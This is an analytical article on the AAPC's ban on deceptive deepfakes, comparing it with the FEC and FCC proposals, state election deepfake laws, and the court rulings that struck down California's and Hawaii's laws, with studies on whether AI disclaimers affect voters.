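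In support, the AAPC quoted Cooksey's concern that parts of the plan fell within the FEC's "exclusive jurisdiction". The day it submitted this argument, Cooksey and his colleagues declined to write a rule of their own, and he explained that they had no power to write the one Public Citizen wanted. The two positions are legally compatible, because Congress can reserve a subject for one agency without letting it ban anything. In practice, they left the matter to Congress, where several bills on deceptive AI were pending.

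### AI calls and texts

The FCC's other proposal, from August 2024, would have required callers who used an AI voice to disclose it at the start of each call. When asking people for consent to receive calls or texts, callers would also have had to explain that some could be AI-generated.

In its letter opposing the plan, the AAPC gave the example of a volunteer who asks ChatGPT to draft a message and then texts it to voters by hand. This objection seems sound, because the FCC's definition included text produced with large language models. The AAPC also suggested that the rule could cover a volunteer who reads an AI-written script aloud in a live call, which is less convincing.

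Another example compared two campaigns that call voters to remind them to vote. One uses an AI version of its candidate's voice, with the candidate's consent, and the other plays a standard recording. Neither voter hears the candidate live, but only the first call would need an AI disclosure, and the voter might hang up before it ended. The AAPC called this use of AI "innocuous". Most voters would disagree, judging by a survey that the AAPC's own foundation later commissioned. If voters care that much, campaigns have a reason to disclose their use of AI even when the message is entirely true.

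In its letter, the AAPC also raised concerns about the cost of legal advice for small campaigns, and objected to a related FCC inquiry into software that would analyse calls in real time to detect fraud. It warned that an incumbent administration could use such powers to monitor its opponents. This concern is serious but has little to do with deepfakes. In its *Advocacy News* of 17 October 2024, the association said it wanted "more targeted rules" for calls and texts. Its letter proposed safeguards for call data but no narrower rule against deceptive AI calls.

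### Was the AAPC consistent?

A group can consistently condemn a practice and oppose a law against it. The AAPC's harshest penalty for a member is expulsion, so it can reasonably set a stricter standard than a government that can impose fines. The Institute for Free Speech, an advocacy group, told the FEC that officials would struggle to distinguish misrepresentation from parody and that trying to do so could chill lawful speech. The AAPC's Ethics Committee has to make the same distinction, but its mistakes do less harm.

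The AAPC had a good case against the two FCC proposals. Both covered honest uses of AI but not deception by other means, so someone who sincerely hated deepfakes could have opposed the proposals as drafted.

The argument that a rule would catch harmless uses of AI is much weaker against the FEC petition. Public Citizen had limited its request to deliberately false content and had made exceptions for labelled fakes and parody, so the rule would not have threatened retouched hair or a chatbot's first draft. Objecting that the petition singled out AI, when people can deceive voters without it, would also have been weak, because the AAPC's own board had singled out AI in May 2023 even though its code already forbade false attacks by any method. If AI fakes warrant a special statement from consultants, it is hard to see why they could not warrant a special rule from the FEC. The better objection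 was that the statute did not authorize such a rule, which commissioners of both parties suspected.

The AAPC's code is also a poor substitute for law, because campaign staff and consultants who never joined can ignore it. The AAPC opposes every new restriction on these people as badly drafted, so it might be expected to offer a better draft, but its two letters to the FCC contain none. Its members may want one, since most of those surveyed in March 2026 favored more regulation, although the question did not refer to any of these proposals.

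Federal policy has changed little since. The Federal Election Commission's *Policy and other guidance* still lists the 2024 interpretive rule. The FEC lost its quorum in the spring of 2025, so it could not have adopted a stronger rule for at least part of the time since. At the FCC, Brendan Carr became chair in January 2025, and the AAPC (2025) told members that he was likely to move away from AI disclosure for broadcast ads. Neither of the FCC's 2024 proposals appears to have become a rule.

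## How did the AAPC's ban compare with state deepfake laws?

State legislatures were much more willing than federal agencies to write rules. California and Texas passed election deepfake laws in 2019, and Washington and Minnesota followed in May 2023, the month of the AAPC's announcement, according to Public Citizen's *Tracker*. By the November 2024 elections, the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, counted 20 states with such laws. Democrats controlled ten of those states, Republicans eight, and the parties shared power in two.

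In June 2026 the National Conference of State Legislatures counted 31 states with political deepfake laws, according to the Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral, state lawmakers struggle* (2026). Of these, 28 required disclaimers, while Maryland, Minnesota and Texas banned certain deepfakes even if they were labeled. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* (July 2026) also counts 31 states but classifies Oregon's law as a fourth ban.

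### A disclaimer law and a ban

Montana enacted SB 25 in May 2025. For 60 days before certain elections, the law requires a disclaimer on deepfakes that falsely depict a candidate. A campaign that adds the disclaimer can run the deepfake.

R Street Institute's *Update on 2025 State Legislation to Regulate Election Deepfakes* (2025) described how Montana would enforce its then-pending bill. A candidate shown in an unlabelled deepfake could ask a court to stop its distribution. The state's commissioner of political practices could also investigate complaints and fine a first offender up to $500, and would have to refer repeat offenders to prosecutors. A felony conviction after three violations could bring up to two years in prison.

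Minnesota's ban, *Use of Deep Fake Technology to Influence Election*, covers recordings and images so realistic that a reasonable person would believe someone said or did something they never did. The fake must depend substantially on technical means, so the ban doesn't cover a human impressionist. Distributing a fake is a crime if the distributor knows or recklessly ignores that it is fake, lacks the depicted person's consent, and intends to injure a candidate or influence an election.

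The ban applies during the 90 days before a party's nominating convention and again once absentee voting has begun. The attorney general, a county or city attorney, the person depicted, or a candidate likely to be harmed by the fake can ask a court to stop it. A first offence normally carries up to 90 days in jail, a fine of up to $1,000, or both. A second offence within five years raises the maximums to five years and $10,000. A candidate for state or local office who is convicted also forfeits the nomination or the office.

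| | AAPC policy | Disclaimer laws | Minnesota's ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Label** | No excuse | Usually makes the content legal | No general exception, but a parody label can take a video outside the law |
| **Intent** | To deceive voters | Varies; some states ask only whether the distributor should have known the content was fake | To injure a candidate or influence an election |
| **Satire** | Allowed if the audience is in on the joke | Usually exempt, in some states only with a label | No express exemption, but the fake must be believable |
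| **Who must comply** | Active members | Usually anyone who sponsors or distributes the content, with exemptions for many broadcasters and platforms | Anyone who distributes it, except stations that federal law obliges to carry a candidate's ad |
| **Penalties** | Reprimand, censure, suspension or expulsion | Court orders and fines, with jail in some states | Court orders, fines, jail and loss of office |

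Because the AAPC doesn't accept disclaimers, its ban is stricter than the law in most states. With the right label, a Montana campaign could probably run a fake video of an opponent taking a bribe, but an AAPC member who made the video would break the association's code. The ban also applies all year and covers federal races, which some states leave out. The Kansas Press Association noted that Louisiana's 2026 law requires no label on a fake of a congressional candidate.

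The AAPC's ban is more lenient about intent than Minnesota's law, which requires intent to influence an election. Nearly every campaign ad is meant to do that, so the requirement excuses few campaigns. The AAPC has to find that the maker meant to deceive, which is harder to prove.

Its penalties are also far weaker than a state's. Maryland, for example, can imprison someone for up to five years.

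### The California case

On 17 September 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed three bills on election deepfakes. AB 2655 required large online platforms to label or remove the deepfakes, and AB 2355 required disclaimers on political ads with AI-generated or substantially altered content. AB 2839 restricted the distribution of deceptive election content in the months around an election.

Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies under the name "Mr. Reagan", sued the same day. In July he had posted a video, labelled as a parody, in which an AI likeness of Kamala Harris said things she had never said. Elon Musk shared it without saying it was a parody. Newsom had singled out the video as illegal under one of the new laws, according to *Kohls v. Ellison*, a page by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents Kohls. The suit challenged AB 2655 and AB 2839 (Pollard, 2025,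 *Kohls v. Bonta*), but not AB 2355, the disclaimer rule for ads.

On 2 October 2024, about a month before the election, Judge John Mendez issued a preliminary ruling that blocked most of AB 2839. The Babylon Bee, a satirical news site, later joined the case, and Musk's company X challenged AB 2655.

Mendez ruled against AB 2655 first, on 5 August 2025. The final judgment of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025) rested on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, the federal law that shields online services from liability for what their users post. Because the decision turned on a conflict between that law and a state law regulating platforms, it offers little guidance on whether a state may restrict the people who make deepfakes.

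The decision on AB 2839, *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), came from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California on 29 August and dealt with free speech directly. Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes. But the law regulated speech by its content, so it had to pass "strict scrutiny", which requires the least restrictive means of serving that interest. He held that the law failed this test and was also unconstitutionally vague.

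He objected to several details of AB 2839. The law punished fakes likely to harm a candidate but not fakes that flattered one, which he considered viewpoint discrimination. It also let candidates post labelled deepfakes of themselves while holding other people to a stricter rule, and it allowed anyone who received the content to sue for damages.

California argued that the law resembled the old rules against defamation and fraud, which the First Amendment permits. Mendez disagreed, because the law punished content "reasonably likely" to cause harm even if no one had relied on the falsehood or been injured.

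California's law exempted satire only if it carried a disclaimer. That requirement was a large part of the problem, as the title of Bloomberg Government's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They ‘Kill the Joke’* (2025) suggests. *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* attributes the California and Hawaii rulings to a failure to exempt satire, which oversimplifies the California ruling. The AAPC handles satire better, since it considers whether the audience will recognize the joke and does not require the satirist to label it.

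California has kept legislating. It enacted another election deepfake bill, AB 502, in September 2026.

### Hawaii and Minnesota

Hawaii's Act 191 was closer to a disclaimer law. It criminalized recklessly distributing materially deceptive election ads unless they carried a suitable label. On a video, the label had to remain visible throughout, in letters at least as large as any other text. The law applied from February of each election year until the general election.

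The Babylon Bee sued again, together with Dawn O'Brien, who posts about Hawaii politics to a few thousand followers. She wanted to share AI images of Governor Josh Green holding signs, one of which read "Satire and parody require labels", but was unwilling to label them. On 30 January 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii ruled for both plaintiffs in *Babylon Bee v. Lopez* (2026). *Regulating Political Deepfakes* (Calvert, 2026) reports that Judge Shanlyn Park permanently barred the state from enforcing the law.

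This should worry states that thought disclaimers were the safe option. Less than a year earlier, R Street Institute had described disclosure as the lighter approach, which no federal court had yet blocked. But Act 191 also carried criminal penalties and required lettering that could cover much of a picture. A law requiring a modest notice on paid ads might survive.

Minnesota's outright ban is still in force. Kohls challenged it too, along with Mary Franson, a state legislator who had shared Musk's unlabelled copy of the Harris video. On 9 February 2026 a federal appeals court refused to block the law while the case continued. According to Colloton's (2026) opinion in *Kohls v. Ellison*, Kohls could not sue because his videos, "labeled as parodies, are not deep fakes under the statute". Franson could sue, but she had waited sixteen months to ask for an injunction against a law she had voted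 for.

The court did not decide whether the ban was constitutional, and the plaintiffs asked for a rehearing in March. X has brought its own challenge. In *Judge Rejects X's Early Attempt To Block Minn. Deepfake Law*, Weld (2025) reported that a judge denied X an early victory because the company had not shown that the law could harm it.

The court's reasoning about Kohls makes bans and disclaimer laws seem more alike than their wording suggests. Under that reasoning, a video is not a deepfake in Minnesota if a clear label stops a reasonable person from believing it, even though the statute has no exception for labels. But the court was discussing parody, and small print saying "AI-generated" might not exempt a realistic fake confession.

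### Why the AAPC can forbid what a state may not

The First Amendment limits how governments can restrict speech but does not bind private associations, so they can set membership conditions that would be unconstitutional as laws. A consultant who dislikes the AAPC's policy can decline to sign the code and keep working, but people in Minnesota cannot opt out of the state's criminal law.

A court would probably strike down the AAPC's policy if a state made it law. The policy regulates speech by content, because it applies to speech about candidates, parties and issues, and its promised "broad standard" could be challenged as vague. It avoids one of California's mistakes by covering flattering deepfakes as well as hostile ones. It also requires an intent to deceive, but Mendez held that this intent is not enough to make false political content fraud.

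### What the AAPC did about state laws

The AAPC's public work on these laws has mostly been to help members follow them. In its email of 20 October 2023, it described new bills in Michigan and proposals in Wyoming, predicted that such bills would increase rapidly the next year, and reminded members of their commitment not to use deepfakes "with the intent to mislead voters". The reminder made sense because few states then had a law requiring the same.

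By September 2024, AAPC members could download a tracker of state AI laws. The AAPC (2024) referred members to the tracker when explaining the California bills, and advised them to understand the new requirements before running digitally made content there. The following month, the AAPC (2024) explained Delaware's new law, which allows altered media with a clear disclosure.

On 8 October 2025, when it counted 26 states with deepfake rules, the AAPC (2025) released a Deepfake Law Compliance Guide. A free summary covers the types of law and the main risks. Members also get checklists and a state-by-state chart of disclaimer rules and penalties. A consultant who works in a dozen states needs tools like these to avoid lawsuits. But a member who follows only the state chart could still break the AAPC's own code, because the association does not accept the disclaimer that most states do.

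Julie Sweet, the AAPC's director of advocacy, has made much the same complaints about state bills that the association made to the FCC. In Campaigns & Elections' *Q&A* (2025), she also objected to laws that let private parties sue and compared regulating AI tools to regulating the printing press.

It is less clear whether the AAPC lobbied on particular bills. In an October 2023 email, it said members had taken their concerns about a California data privacy bill to the sponsors and a legislative committee, but it mentioned nothing similar on AI. In January 2025 the AAPC (2025) invited members worried about pending AI bills to get in touch. No public evidence has turned up that it opposed, supported or shaped a specific state deepfake law.

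### Do the labels work?

Most state laws depend on voters noticing a disclaimer and drawing the right conclusion from it. In 2024 New York University's Center on Technology Policy tested this with about 1,000 people, according to Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads*. Scott Brennen, who led the study, explained its design in Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024).

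Each participant saw two ads for invented candidates in county commission races. The ads carried Michigan's label, Florida's label or none, and appeared to come from a Republican, a Democrat or a candidate with no clear party. Participants then rated the candidates' appeal and trustworthiness and the ads' accuracy.

The labels lowered ratings of the candidate who ran the ad. The effect was small, partly because many viewers never noticed the label. It appeared when the candidate belonged to the viewer's own party or to no party. Brennen attributes this to people already rating the other party's candidates so low that their ratings could hardly fall further.

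In attack ads, the label hurt the attacker but didn't help the candidate under attack. This counts against disclaimer laws, whose main purpose is to protect the person in the fake. But the ads may not have done much damage for a label to repair, since viewers rated attacker and target about equally when there was no label. A supporter of the laws could also say that hurting the attacker is good if it discourages deepfakes.

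That defence works only if the burden falls on deceivers. Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds* reported that the AAPC Foundation tested this with a mock ad for a mayoral candidate. One version used no AI, while the other used the same script but had AI generate the candidate's voice and facial expressions. The researchers showed each version with and without the line "This ad has been manipulated or generated by artificial intelligence", and recorded viewers' reactions from moment to moment.

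Approval dropped sharply when the label appeared, and the label increased mistrust even of the ad made without AI. Larger type reduced trust more, while many viewers missed the smaller type. The article gives no sample size or effect sizes, and the foundation belongs to an industry with an interest in lighter labelling. Its result is still plausible and agrees with the earlier experiment, so viewers seem to react against the label whatever the ad contains.

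Other experiments suggest that labels can have little effect even when people believe them. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested written messages on four policies, including drug imports and geoengineering. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. Although 92% of those shown an authorship label believed it, the labels had no significant effect on persuasion. This is weaker evidence about fabricated events, because an argument can be sound no matter who wrote it.

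The evidence for labels is stronger for misleading AI images. The Kansas Press Association article describes two experiments with 7,579 Americans, in which labels made people less likely to believe the posts' claims. But labels that only identified the content as AI-generated did little to reduce people's willingness to share or otherwise engage with it. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher quoted in Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), said viewers may keep negative feelings about a public figure even when they know the footage is synthetic.

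These findings support the AAPC's view that a label should not excuse a deceptive video and that broad labelling rules hurt honest campaigns. Disclaimers may still be useful, but the findings suggest that states should care more about their wording. Florida's label says that generative AI helped to create the video, while Michigan's says that the video shows speech or conduct "that did not occur". Brennen found that viewers of Michigan's label tended to suspect ordinary video editing instead of AI, but a voter who sees a fake confession mostly needs to know that the confession did not happen.
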